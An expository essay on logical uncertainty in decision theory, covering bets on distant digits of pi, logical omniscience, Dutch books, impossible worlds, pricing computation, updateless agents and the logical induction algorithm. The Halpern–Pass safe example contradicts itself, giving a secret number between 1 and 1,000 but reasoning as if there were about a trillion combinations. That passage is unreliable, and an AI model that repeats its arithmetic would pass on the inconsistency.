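# Agents Whose Utilities Depend on Unresolved Mathematical Facts

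## Uncertainty about mathematics and why it troubles decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. An agent can be a person, a company or a machine, as long as it believes some things more firmly than others and prefers some outcomes to others. The usual examples concern facts about the world, such as tomorrow's weather or the result of a coin toss. But a choice can also depend on a mathematical fact that is already settled and that the agent could in principle work out but has not.

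The standard example is a distant digit of pi. The record for computing pi is 314 trillion decimal digits, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), and the digit in place 10^100 is far beyond that. Five of the ten possible digits are even and five are odd, and nobody has a reason to favour either group, so a probability of one half seems right for the digit being even, as it does for a fair coin landing heads. But while the coin could land either way without contradicting anything anyone knows, one of the two answers about the digit contradicts the definition of pi, so an agent that gives each answer a probability of one half is giving that probability to something impossible.

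This uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called *logical uncertainty*, or sometimes "computational uncertainty". A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss, like the parity of the digit here, is called a *logical coin*.

No theorem justifies the even odds. Mathematicians suspect that pi is normal, meaning that in the long run all digits appear equally often, as do all blocks of digits of the same length. But nobody has proved it, as Razeto and Rossi note in *Can π generate itself?* (2026). Their own evidence is statistical. They cut the 314 trillion digits into blocks, read each pair of blocks as a point in a square, and counted how many of some 22 trillion points fell inside a quarter circle. The resulting estimate of pi was accurate to within the error expected from random points. Mathematicians know just as little about the square root of 2. Even whether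 0 and 1 are equally common among its binary digits is an open question, according to *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false* (2026). A proof that pi is normal would still leave the parity open because, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the digit in place 10^100 is one particular digit, not a random draw.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual model of a rational agent. The agent assigns a probability to each way things might be and a utility to each outcome, which measures how much it wants that outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

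Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one ordinary and one with heads on both sides. An agent takes one out without looking, watches a friend toss it once, and may then pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if the next toss lands heads. The agent values each dollar equally, so dollars can stand for utility.

The agent's *prior*, the probabilities it holds before it learns or computes anything further, is 1/2 for each coin. The chance of heads on any one toss is then 3/4, so buying a ticket before seeing a toss gains $7.50 − $6 = $1.50 on average. *Updating* means revising those probabilities in light of what the agent sees. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the two-headed coin rises to 2/3, since that coin always lands heads and the ordinary one lands heads half the time. The chance of another head becomes 5/6, and buying the ticket gains $2.33 on average. If the first toss lands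 tails, the coin must be the ordinary one, so the ticket is worth $5 and buying it loses $1 on average. The agent should therefore buy the ticket only if the first toss lands heads.

The agent could have reached the same answer before the first toss by comparing policies. A *policy* specifies what the agent will do for each thing it might observe or compute. Of the four policies here, always buying has an expected value of $1.50 under the prior, never buying $0, buying only after tails −$0.25, and buying only after heads $1.75.

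The two methods agree because the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each thing the agent might see: 3/4 times its gain after heads, plus 1/4 times its gain after tails. What the agent does after tails affects only the tails term, so it can maximize each term separately, which is what an agent does when it updates first and then chooses.

### Why the rules of probability leave no room for doubt about a digit

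All this works smoothly for coins in drawers. For digits of pi the trouble starts with the probabilities. Yuan gives three rules that a coherent set of probabilities for mathematical statements must obey, once the agent accepts some axioms:

- A statement that is true by logic alone has probability 1.
- Equivalent statements have the same probability.
- The probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

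If the axioms prove a statement, then for anyone who accepts the axioms that statement is equivalent to a truth of logic, so the second rule gives it probability 1. When A in the third rule is a truth of logic, the probabilities of B and "not B" must add up to 1, so a statement that the axioms refute gets probability 0. A finite calculation decides whether a given digit of pi is even, and the written steps of that calculation would be a proof. The rules therefore require a probability of 0 or 1 for the claim that the digit is even, whether or not anybody has done the calculation.

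Standard probability theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Yuan attributes to Gaifman a theorem that holding coherent probabilities amounts to picking at random a structure in which the axioms hold and checking what is true there. The agent can therefore still be unsure of a statement that holds in some of these structures and fails in others, such as the consistency of the usual axioms of arithmetic. But it can't be unsure of the digits of pi, because all the structures agree about them.

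*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a more everyday example. Someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, and you have ten seconds. You need only say "181 and 457" to collect the money. This answer follows from simple facts of which you are very sure, so by the rules of probability you should be very sure of it too, but you are not. Being slightly unsure of the simple facts doesn't solve the problem. If two premises each have a probability above 0.99, the chance that at least one of them is false is below 0.02, so anything they jointly entail must have a probability above 0.98. The same textbook points out that if two ideal agents played chess, they would agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move.

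Logical omniscience is a reasonable idealization for many purposes, but not for this one, because it removes the uncertainty being studied. A logically omniscient agent bets on the correct parity of the digit without needing to calculate, so a real agent cannot use the model to decide how long to calculate before acting. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the bet on a digit of pi as a difficulty for his own theory along these lines. The model also cannot represent learning by thought, because it gives every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1, and updating never changes those probabilities.

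Yet people do learn by thought. In 2016 Yuan could still cite the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as something mathematicians believed to a degree. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. This changed what people were entitled to believe about the primes without changing any fact about them, and the standard rules don't account for such a change.

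An agent can't just assign each parity a probability of one half and leave the rest of its reasoning unchanged. Bloom and Demski show why in *Logical Uncertainty*. One of the two parities is false, and in ordinary logic a falsehood implies everything, including that the agent wins $1 billion. Since the agent gives that parity a probability of one half, a bet on the digit looks worth at least $500 million. The mistake is to treat what logically follows from a parity as what the agent would get if that parity were true. For a simple bet, the agent can look up its winnings in the terms of the bet and ignore whatever else follows logically. It still needs a principled way to assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to settled facts, and logical induction, which Yuan's essay describes, is the most developed attempt to provide one.

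### The world, mathematics, and one's own place in the world

Logical uncertainty is easy to confuse with other kinds of ignorance. An agent can resolve uncertainty about mathematics by calculating, without the new observations it would need to resolve uncertainty about the world.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would produce, so all his uncertainty is about the world. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than it is and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so she, like real agents, can have all the information that settles a question and still not know the answer.

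An agent can also know all the relevant facts and mathematics and still not know where it is. Suppose a technician runs the same program on two robots in identical rooms, one in Oslo and one in Lima, and tells both robots so. Both know every fact about the arrangement, but neither knows which city it is in. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. More calculation would not resolve it. Looking out a window could, but the robot would learn only its own place in the arrangement.

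In practice these kinds of uncertainty mix. Alpöge's proof is a 17-million-line library for Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and is too long for anyone to read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on dozens of people who reported that the library compiled without errors, and on several independent checking programs written in different programming languages. Those reports are observations of machines, but they are also excellent evidence that a mathematical claim is true. A printout showing a 4 at a given position in pi is likewise evidence about that digit, provided the computer worked.

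### Payoffs that depend on mathematics, and preferences that do

A mathematical fact can affect a decision by determining what an act will bring about or how much the agent wants that outcome. A ticket that pays $10 if the digit is even is an example of the first. The buyer knows that they want money, and the digit determines whether the ticket pays.

Now take a trustee whose only wish is to carry out a will, and suppose the will says to build a hospital if the digit is even and a library if it is odd. The trustee knows exactly what each act will produce. What it does not know is which building it wants. If m stands for the parity of the digit, the expected utilities of an act are

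- for the ticket: the sum over m of P(m) × U(outcome of the act, given m);
- for the trustee: the sum over m of P(m) × U_m(outcome of the act).

In the ticket's formula, m is part of the outcome, while in the trustee's it is attached to the utility function. The arithmetic is the same for an agent acting alone. If the right building has utility 1 and the wrong one 0, and each parity has probability one half, the hospital and the library both have an expected utility of one half.

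The trustee's problem still differs from the ticket holder's in two ways. First, the ticket holder will eventually learn the digit's parity, because the money arrives or it doesn't. The trustee could observe the finished hospital for a century without learning whether it was the right thing to build, and could find out only by calculating the digit. Second, a dollar is worth the same to the ticket holder whichever parity is true, but the trustee needs a common scale for the two cases. If the money would cover either one hospital or two libraries, the trustee has to know whether two libraries, if libraries are what matters, outweigh one hospital, if hospitals are. Neither the world nor the digit fixes that exchange rate, so the will would have to specify it.

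### Predictors, and two kinds of agent

So far the agent has not faced a *predictor*, a party whose actions depend on what it expects the agent to do. The predictor is usually called Omega and assumed to be very rarely wrong. In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses an ordinary fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid after tails. Omega explains these rules, shows the agent that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the $100.

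An *updateful agent* chooses each act using its current probabilities, which reflect everything it has learned. After seeing tails, it refuses to pay, because paying would cost $100 and bring nothing in return. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have predicted that the agent would refuse on tails, and so would have paid it nothing.

An *updateless agent* follows the policy that is best by its prior, even after it learns which case it is in. By the prior, paying has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays the $100. *Updateless decision theories*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, credits Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov with inventing theories of this type and says that agents using them also resist simple forms of blackmail.

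These agents would have behaved identically in the case of the two coins in the drawer. They behave differently here because what the agent does after tails now also affects the heads term, so the sum can no longer be split into independent terms. Arbital describes the boundary similarly. Updateful reasoning suits problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does given what it actually observed, while updateless reasoning also covers problems in which the payoff depends on what it would have done given some other observation.

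The problem gets harder when a logical coin replaces the ordinary one. As Bloom and Demski observe, air currents and muscle movements determine how an ordinary coin lands, but anyone can picture it landing the other way. It is much harder to picture a different digit of pi. An agent that has computed the digit and found it odd would have to give weight to the case in which it is even, which the agent knows to be contradictory. An agent that does this is *logically updateless*, meaning that it is updateless about mathematical facts as well as about observations. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant listed logical updatelessness among the major open problems of decision theory.

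The first four cases have no predictor. They are a bet on one digit, the pricing of a long run of digits, stakes that depend on unproved mathematics, and a goal defined by an unfinished calculation. In these cases the agent can act on its best current probabilities, and the difficulty is working out what those should be and how much computation is worth doing to improve them. In the next five cases, another party acts on what it expects the agent to do. Good probabilities are then not enough, because the agent must also decide whether to act on its current probabilities or on those it held before doing the calculation.

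## A bet on one distant digit of pi

In the simplest of the nine cases, a person must bet money on a distant digit of pi, and nothing else depends on the answer. Savage used this bet in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) as an objection to his own axioms, which are a standard foundation for expected utility theory. To comply fully with the axioms, the person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory to account for the effort of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

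The axioms don't strictly require the bettor to calculate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the principle of maximizing expected utility ranks acts and leaves open how the agent arrives at them, so a bettor who guesses the correct parity has complied. But nobody can reliably give the correct parity without calculating, and a theory that assumes logical omniscience gives the bettor no reason to calculate.

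### What the calculation is worth

Suppose a rented computer could calculate the digit, and a bettor wins $100 for correctly saying whether it is odd or even and nothing for a wrong answer. At even odds, a guess is worth $50. Computing the digit first is worth $100 minus the cost of computing, so it is better than guessing only if it costs less than $50. If the bettor must name the exact digit, a guess is right one time in ten and is worth $10, so computing is better as long as it costs less than $90. The same computation is worth $40 more in the second bet because a guess is less likely to win.

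The bettor may also have a shortcut that gets the parity right nine times in ten. It raises the value of the bet from $50 to $90, so it is worth up to $40. Once the bettor has run it, the full calculation can add only $10. If the shortcut costs $5 and the full calculation costs $30, the average return after costs is $50 for guessing, $70 for the full calculation, $65 for the shortcut followed by the full calculation, and $85 for the shortcut alone. The bettor should therefore run only the shortcut, even though this leaves a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact that the axioms settle.

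Under the ordinary rule for buying information, the bettor should pay no more for the computation than the amount by which it would raise, on average, the value of the best available bet. But to apply this rule, the bettor must start with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 that the digit is even, which the standard theory forbids.

### A bookmaker who may have done the sum

The best-known defence of the rules of probability is the Dutch book argument. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together lose the agent money whatever happens. For example, a bettor might be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is even, and $60 for one that pays $100 if it is odd. A bookmaker who knows nothing about pi can sell the bettor both tickets, pay out $100 and keep $20.

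Suppose a more sensible bettor values each ticket at $50, and the digit is in fact odd. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* defines coherent probabilities as those that allow no series of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. Mathematical truths hold in all those states, so the "even" ticket loses in all of them, and buying it for even a cent counts as a Dutch book. Taken literally, the Dutch book argument implies that this bettor is as irrational as the one who pays $120 for $100.

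That verdict is hard to accept, because the second bookmaker has to know that the digit is odd, while the first can work out the winning trade from the bettor's prices alone. In the second case, a bookmaker who has computed no more than the bettor can't tell which ticket to sell. A bookmaker who has peeked at a covered coin can likewise take money from a bettor who gives even odds on it, and nobody would call that bettor incoherent.

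The argument would be too weak if it covered only bookmakers who do no mathematics. Someone who gives even odds that 17 × 19 is 323 has made a mistake worth correcting, but a bookmaker needs a little arithmetic to exploit it. To be useful, the argument needs a limit on how much the bookmaker may compute, and it doesn't include one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides a limit by requiring only that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) also models traders with limited computing power, as part of an account of fair bets on unproved mathematics. MacFie acknowledges that "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would leave a statement short of certainty, would involve some subjective judgement.

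A bettor's prices also no longer reveal their beliefs if the bookmaker may have computed the digit. Suppose the bettor thinks there is a 20% chance that the bookmaker knows the digit and is offering the losing ticket, and that otherwise the bookmaker picked a ticket at random. The ticket on offer is then worth 80% of $50, or $40. The bettor will not pay $50 for either ticket, even though they gave each parity a probability of one half before the offer and still would if they knew the bookmaker was ignorant of the digit. Inferring probabilities from betting prices in a Dutch book argument therefore requires assuming that the bettor learns nothing from being offered the bet.

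### Repairs to the rules

Garber thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Under the standard rules, only the first kind of ignorance is irrational. Garber also shows that the problem affects the empirical sciences. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But under the usual rule for updating, an observation that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory entailed the oddity, a logical fact that a logically omniscient agent would already have known.

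One repair lets probabilities change through thought alone. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) credits the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage with the first discussion of an agent that treats inconsistent states of the world as possible and rules them out as it thinks. The statistician I. J. Good likewise wrote of "evolving" probabilities. On this view, Savage's bettor can assign a probability of one half to an even digit before the calculation and 0 or 1 after it.

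This fits what people do, but Garber thinks it has serious drawbacks. Coherence becomes a goal the agent approaches, so the theorems of probability would describe its beliefs only at the end of inquiry. The model also gives the agent too little guidance before then. When an agent discovers that a hypothesis entails some evidence, it must become certain of the evidence given the hypothesis and adjust its other beliefs to fit. It can do so in ways that make the hypothesis more or less likely, and the model doesn't determine which.

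Garber's own repair keeps coherence but coarsens the agent's language, treating a sentence such as "hypothesis h entails evidence e" as a single symbol. The symbol has no internal structure in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so coherence doesn't force its probability to 0 or 1, and the agent can update on it like any other fact. An extra rule gives the symbol some of its meaning by requiring an agent who is certain of h, and certain that h entails e, to be certain of e. One could also treat "the digit is even" as a single symbol.

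The resulting ignorance is oddly selective. The agent must still be certain of every truth that follows from "and", "or" and "not", including truths too long for anybody to check. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out, the agent may doubt an entailment that is no harder to see, merely because the language represents it by a single symbol.

Haim Gaifman instead ties the limit to the agent's resources, requiring coherence only over a restricted set of sentences and the deductions the agent can carry out. The bettor's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must then add up to 1, because seeing this takes one step, but they need not agree with the result of a quadrillion-step calculation. This approach needs a cutoff that logic alone doesn't determine, since every step of the calculation is easy and an agent that must always take one more easy step will eventually compute the digit.

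Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane turn to the version of coherence developed by Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability. De Finetti asks an agent for prices only on the quantities it chooses to assess, and requires that no combination of bets at those prices be a sure loss. The bettor can therefore price the digit without having a probability for every statement in arithmetic. Whether that price is coherent depends on what "sure" means. If it means a loss in every logically possible case, only one price is coherent, because the digit has only one possible value. If it means a loss in every case the bettor has not yet ruled out, doubt about the digit is the same in kind as doubt about a covered coin. This second standard is weaker, because a bettor who has noticed few logical connections has few ways to violate it.

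More recently, Fleisher argues in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* that the best solution to Garber's puzzle is to treat an agent's beliefs as stored in separate fragments, not all available at once. Einstein could then have known the theory and the facts about Mercury without having put the two together. This fits scientists better than it fits Savage's bettor, who may have the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic in mind together and still have the whole calculation to do. If the beliefs in each fragment obey the ordinary rules of probability, the bettor is also certain of the digit in every fragment.

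### Worlds in which the arithmetic comes out differently

An agent that is unsure of a digit treats as possible some cases that could not occur, which philosophers call *impossible possible worlds*. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, shows why the usual economic model, Savage's framework, has trouble without them. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1 and otherwise holds $200. Suppose the digit is not a 1. Savage's framework describes an option by what it pays in each possible state of the world, and the box pays $200 in all of them, so the framework treats it as equivalent to $200 in cash. Yet a cautious person who considers the ten digits equally likely might well take the $100, because the box is worth $180 on average but could be empty.

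Lipman gives several reasons not to add the impossible states to the model. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, the model needs at least 100,000 states, though only one is actually possible, and Savage's method assumes that the agent has orderly preferences over every way of attaching payoffs to them. That is an odd assumption to make about an agent defined by its inability to work everything out. Some of the new states are also hard to make sense of. For example, modeling an agent that misses that 200 times 1 is 200 would require a state in which multiplication works as usual but 200 times 1 is something else.

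Lipman's most important reason is that Savage's method also relies on what the agent would prefer after learning any given fact. If the model includes impossible states, the agent might learn that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*. The agent would then have no sensible way to choose an envelope.

So Lipman works backwards from the agent's preferences among ordinary options, given only consistent information, to the impossible states needed to explain them. If the agent takes the $100, it must think the box might be empty, so the model includes a state in which the digit is a 1. This avoids all three problems and works under very weak conditions. The approach suits an economist who wants to describe people's choices, but it is less useful to Savage's bettor, who wants advice, because it takes the bettor's choice as given and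 finds states to fit it.

### Putting a price on computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, account for the effort of computation, which Savage's theory leaves out. Their agent chooses a program instead of an act, and its utility can depend on the program's complexity, such as its running time, as well as on the program's answer. In their main example, the agent receives a number and must decide whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. The agent might reasonably prefer a quick test that is usually right, and that passes if it runs out of time, to a slow test that is always right.

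But for any particular number, one of two trivial programs gives the right answer with almost no computation, either the one that prints "prime" or the one that prints "not prime". Savage's bettor is in the same position. A one-line program prints the correct parity, but the bettor doesn't know which line to write. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe two ways to deal with this. The agent can choose its program before it sees the number, so that the program has to handle many inputs. Or the agent can assign probabilities to states that differ in whether the number is prime, how long each program runs and what it prints. Many of those states contradict mathematics, so the second approach again requires impossible worlds.

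How much testing is worthwhile depends on the stakes. With $1,000 to win or lose, any answer with more than a 50.05% chance of being right beats passing. If the number is a random one below 2^40, which is about a trillion, the agent can say "not prime" without looking and be right about 96% of the time, because primes are rare. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use harsher terms. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, playing safe earns $1, and the number is a random odd number with n binary digits. An answer now has to be about 99.9% likely to be right. They suggest that most people would play safe once n is large, but for very large n this is no longer the best choice. Beyond roughly 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in a thousand is prime, and saying "composite" without any calculation beats playing safe. (All this supposes an agent with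 no computer, since fast tests for primes exist.)

The framework also assigns a value to learning how to calculate. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent can buy the first 20. These cut the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. For an agent with time to try about a million, the expected prize rises from about $1 to the full $1,000,000. By the usual measure, the 20 digits are worthless, because each of the thousand numbers remains as likely as before. Similarly, Savage's bettor could sensibly pay for a faster method of computing digits of pi, even though the method by itself is no evidence for either parity.

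Some apparent failings can look reasonable when thinking reduces an agent's utility. Halpern and colleagues consider two people who start with slightly different opinions, read the same sequence of evidence and lose a little utility for each item they read. If the early items point one way and the later ones point more strongly the other way, one person may become confident enough to stop early while the other reads on, and they reach opposite conclusions. Neither has made an error by the model's standards. Savage's bettor similarly stops after the easy shortcut.

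Other ways of penalizing computation give different results. *Algorithmic Rationality* applies the framework to games with several players and shows that a penalty for randomizing can leave rock-paper-scissors with no equilibrium: each player would do better by switching to a fixed move, which the other could then beat. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* instead reduces a player's payoff as computing time passes. In its main example, one player picks a number and the other wins by factoring it, so whether the first player can expect to win depends on how hard factoring is.

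In *Algorithmic Rationality*, running a program lowers a player's utility, but working out which program is best does not. Halpern and Pass defend this assumption for players who know from experience how the programs behave. A newcomer lacks that knowledge. Savage's bettor might spend an hour estimating whether the digit would cost more than $50 to compute, and deciding whether to spend that hour also takes time.

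Lipman's 1991 paper addresses this regress by starting with the acts open to the agent, then adding every way of computing which act is best, then every way of choosing among those computations, and so on. The set of options may still be growing after infinitely many rounds, but Lipman proves that continuing far enough beyond them always produces a set that already includes every way the agent has of improving its choice. He uses this construction, which the agent doesn't carry out itself, to show that one can consistently describe an agent that chooses the best option with the costs of thinking included. This partly answers Savage's worry about paradox. "Best" here means best as the agent sees it, and the agent may be badly wrong about how long a calculation will take. A bettor who doesn't know how long it will take still has to guess roughly at the cost, compare it with $50, and not spend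 too long on the comparison.

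## Pricing a long run of digits: logical induction

Savage's bettor faces a single digit, and one result isn't enough to judge a price of one half. In the second case, the agent builds up a record. On each day n, it must state the chance that the digit of pi in place 10^n is even. Proofs that settle the digits also arrive, but they fall further and further behind the prices. A patient observer can compare the proven digits with the earlier prices and, if the prices are wrong in some regular way, make money from them.

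Garrabrant and colleagues built their theory of *logical induction* on that possibility. They count an agent's probabilities as reasonable if no efficient betting strategy makes unlimited profit against them at limited risk, and they give an algorithm that meets this standard.

### Earlier attempts

An agent can easily get the probabilities right eventually. It can give every statement probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a statement's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, every theorem has probability 1 and everything else has 0. But until the agent has calculated a digit, it gives probability 0 to both "even" and "odd". In 2012, Abram Demski published an algorithm whose probabilities become fully coherent in the limit, even for statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, but these probabilities may also be poor before then.

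Hacking's reply to Savage and Paul Christiano's related 2014 proposal both let an agent be uncertain about a digit of pi until it has proved what the digit is. But, as Garrabrant and colleagues object, neither gives the agent a rule for choosing a probability in the meantime.

Some attractive requirements also conflict. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an agent's confidence in a general law should approach certainty as it checks more and more instances. Marcus Hutter and colleagues, who wanted the same property, defined a promising probability assignment in 2013, but Sawin and Demski showed that no algorithm can approximate it. More generally, no algorithm can approximate coherent probabilities that have Gaifman's property, so logical inductors give that property up.

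The most natural method is to start with a prior and update on each new theorem as one would on the result of a coin toss. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) shows that an adversary can manipulate such an agent's probabilities by choosing which theorems to prove to it. Suppose the agent gives a statement A probability 1/2. To lower this, the adversary looks for a statement B that follows from A, but that the agent considers only 50% likely if A is true. The adversary then proves to the agent that A implies B. This rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4. That leaves 1/4 for A and 1/2 for its negation, so the probability of A falls to 1/3 after rescaling. A second proof of the same kind lowers it to 1/5. The adversary can raise it again by proving similar implications from the negation of A.

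The agent's probability for A can swing up and down forever, even though every proof is valid and the agent updates correctly each time. If the axioms neither prove nor refute A, the adversary never runs out of suitable proofs. To stop the adversary, the agent would have to assign a probability above 1/2 to everything that follows from A. An algorithm that did so would separate the consequences of A from the statements that A refutes, and no algorithm can do that for arithmetic. Sam Eisenstat later found a prior and an update rule that avoid the problem. Logical induction also avoids it, because its algorithm does not update on theorems in this way.

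### Shares, proofs and traders

We can treat the agent's probability for a mathematical statement as the price at which it will buy or sell a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent assigns probability 0.40 to the digit in place 10^100 being even, anyone may buy a share in that statement from it, or sell it one, for 40 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the slow mechanical source of theorems a *deductive process*. In their standard example, the theorems available on day n are those with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. They compare this to a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database. A proof that works out the digit in place 10^n step by step is vastly longer than n characters, so it arrives long after day n.

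A *trader* is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, given that day's prices and all earlier ones. It must be efficient, meaning that the number of steps it takes to produce the rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n^50. The rule must also be continuous, so that a very small change in a price causes only a very small change in the number of shares traded.

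A trader can profit without predicting any digit of pi whenever the prices of "even" and "odd" don't add up to $1, just as the bookmaker did by selling a bettor both tickets. Traders of this kind correct inconsistencies in the prices without interpreting the statements.

### The criterion, and one trader who applies it

On any given day a trader holds many shares that no proof has settled. The definition therefore values its holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every statement, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything proved by day n true. Until the parity of the digit in place 10^100 is proved, that digit is even in some plausible worlds and odd in others. The worlds with the wrong parity contradict arithmetic, so they are impossible possible worlds, like those in Lipman's model of an agent that is not logically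 omniscient.

In a plausible world W, a trader's net worth on day n is

- the sum, over all its trades up to day n, of (shares bought) × (W's value for the statement − the price paid),

where the value is 1 if the statement is true in W and 0 if it is false, and a sale counts as a negative purchase. A trader *exploits* the market if the set of these net worths, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A computable sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* for a given deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

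Under this definition, a trader can profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the proof of "A or B" arrives, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

Now suppose the agent prices "even" at 0.40 every day, although half the digits are even. A trader that buys one share a day pays 40 cents for something worth 50 cents on average. After proofs have settled 1,000 of its shares, it has paid $400 for them and collected about $500.

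As it stands, this trader does not exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. By day 1,000 it has spent $400, but proofs may have settled only a dozen of the digits. In one plausible world all the other digits are odd, and the trader has lost nearly $400. By day 10,000 the possible loss has grown to nearly $4,000.

The remedy is to cap the number of unsettled shares. The trader in the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues buys one share, waits for a proof to settle it, and only then buys another. At any time it risks 40 cents plus whatever it has lost on settled shares. Settled shares gain 10 cents each on average, so a bad start can lose it only a finite amount. Its profit may grow very slowly because the waits between purchases can be long, but the criterion has no deadline, so a price that stays at 0.40 forever violates it.

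Checking whether a share is still unsettled can take longer than an efficient trader is allowed, so on day n the trader runs the check for a limited number of steps and treats the share as unsettled until some check finishes. Its orders must also change continuously with the price, so instead of stopping abruptly at a threshold, it can buy a whole share at 0.40 or less, half a share at 0.425, and nothing at 0.45 or more.

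### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to find prices that none of the infinitely many efficient traders can exploit. It starts from a method for doing this against a single trader.

Even one trader poses a problem, because its orders depend on the prices and the prices have to depend on its orders. The algorithm handles this circularity with a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader wants at that price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Within those limits, the price rises if the trader wants to buy and falls if it wants to sell. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, so does the adjustment, and a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer then guarantees a *fixed point*, a set of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At a fixed point the trader wants no shares, or it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit in any world.

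At a price of 0.42, the digit buyer buys 0.6 of a share, so the adjustment raises the price to its ceiling of 1. From 0.45 to 1 it buys nothing and the price doesn't move, so every price in that range is a fixed point. If a mirror-image trader that sells above 0.55 is added, only prices from 0.45 to 0.55 remain fixed points. Traders that react to smaller errors narrow the range further.

The algorithm approximates the fixed point. On day n, it tries finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the day's trades gain at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the trader's total profit never exceeds $1.

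Next, the algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one. A reckless trader's losses could then offset a good trader's gains, so the algorithm first gives each trader a budget. Each day, it shrinks the trader's orders as needed to keep its total loss in every plausible world within that budget. For instance, if a trader with a $2 budget has already lost $1.50 in some plausible world and its new orders risk another $1 there, the algorithm halves all its orders for the day. A trader that would never have used up its budget trades exactly as before.

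No algorithm can compute in advance how large a budget each trader needs, so the combined trader includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars trades at 1/2^(k+b) of full size. Trader k joins only on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite. Together, the copies can lose at most $2.

Each day the algorithm sets its prices against this combined trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, then one of its budgeted copies could too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 elsewhere, so its own profit would also be unlimited. But the prices limit the firm's profit to $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

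The algorithm receives only a stream of facts such as "statement 92,305 or statement 19,666 is true", with no explanation of what pi or even a number is. The traders supply everything else in its prices.

### Convergence

The price of every statement converges to a limit. If the price of some statement kept moving between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. The theorem holds for every order of proofs that an algorithm could generate, so Demski's adversary can make an inductor's price for a statement swing a finite number of times, but not forever.

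In the limit the prices obey all the rules of coherent probability, so the price for each digit of pi ends at 0 or 1. If the axioms leave a statement open, its price ends strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0 because a trader could exploit that by spending 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but as the price went to 0 it would own ever more shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

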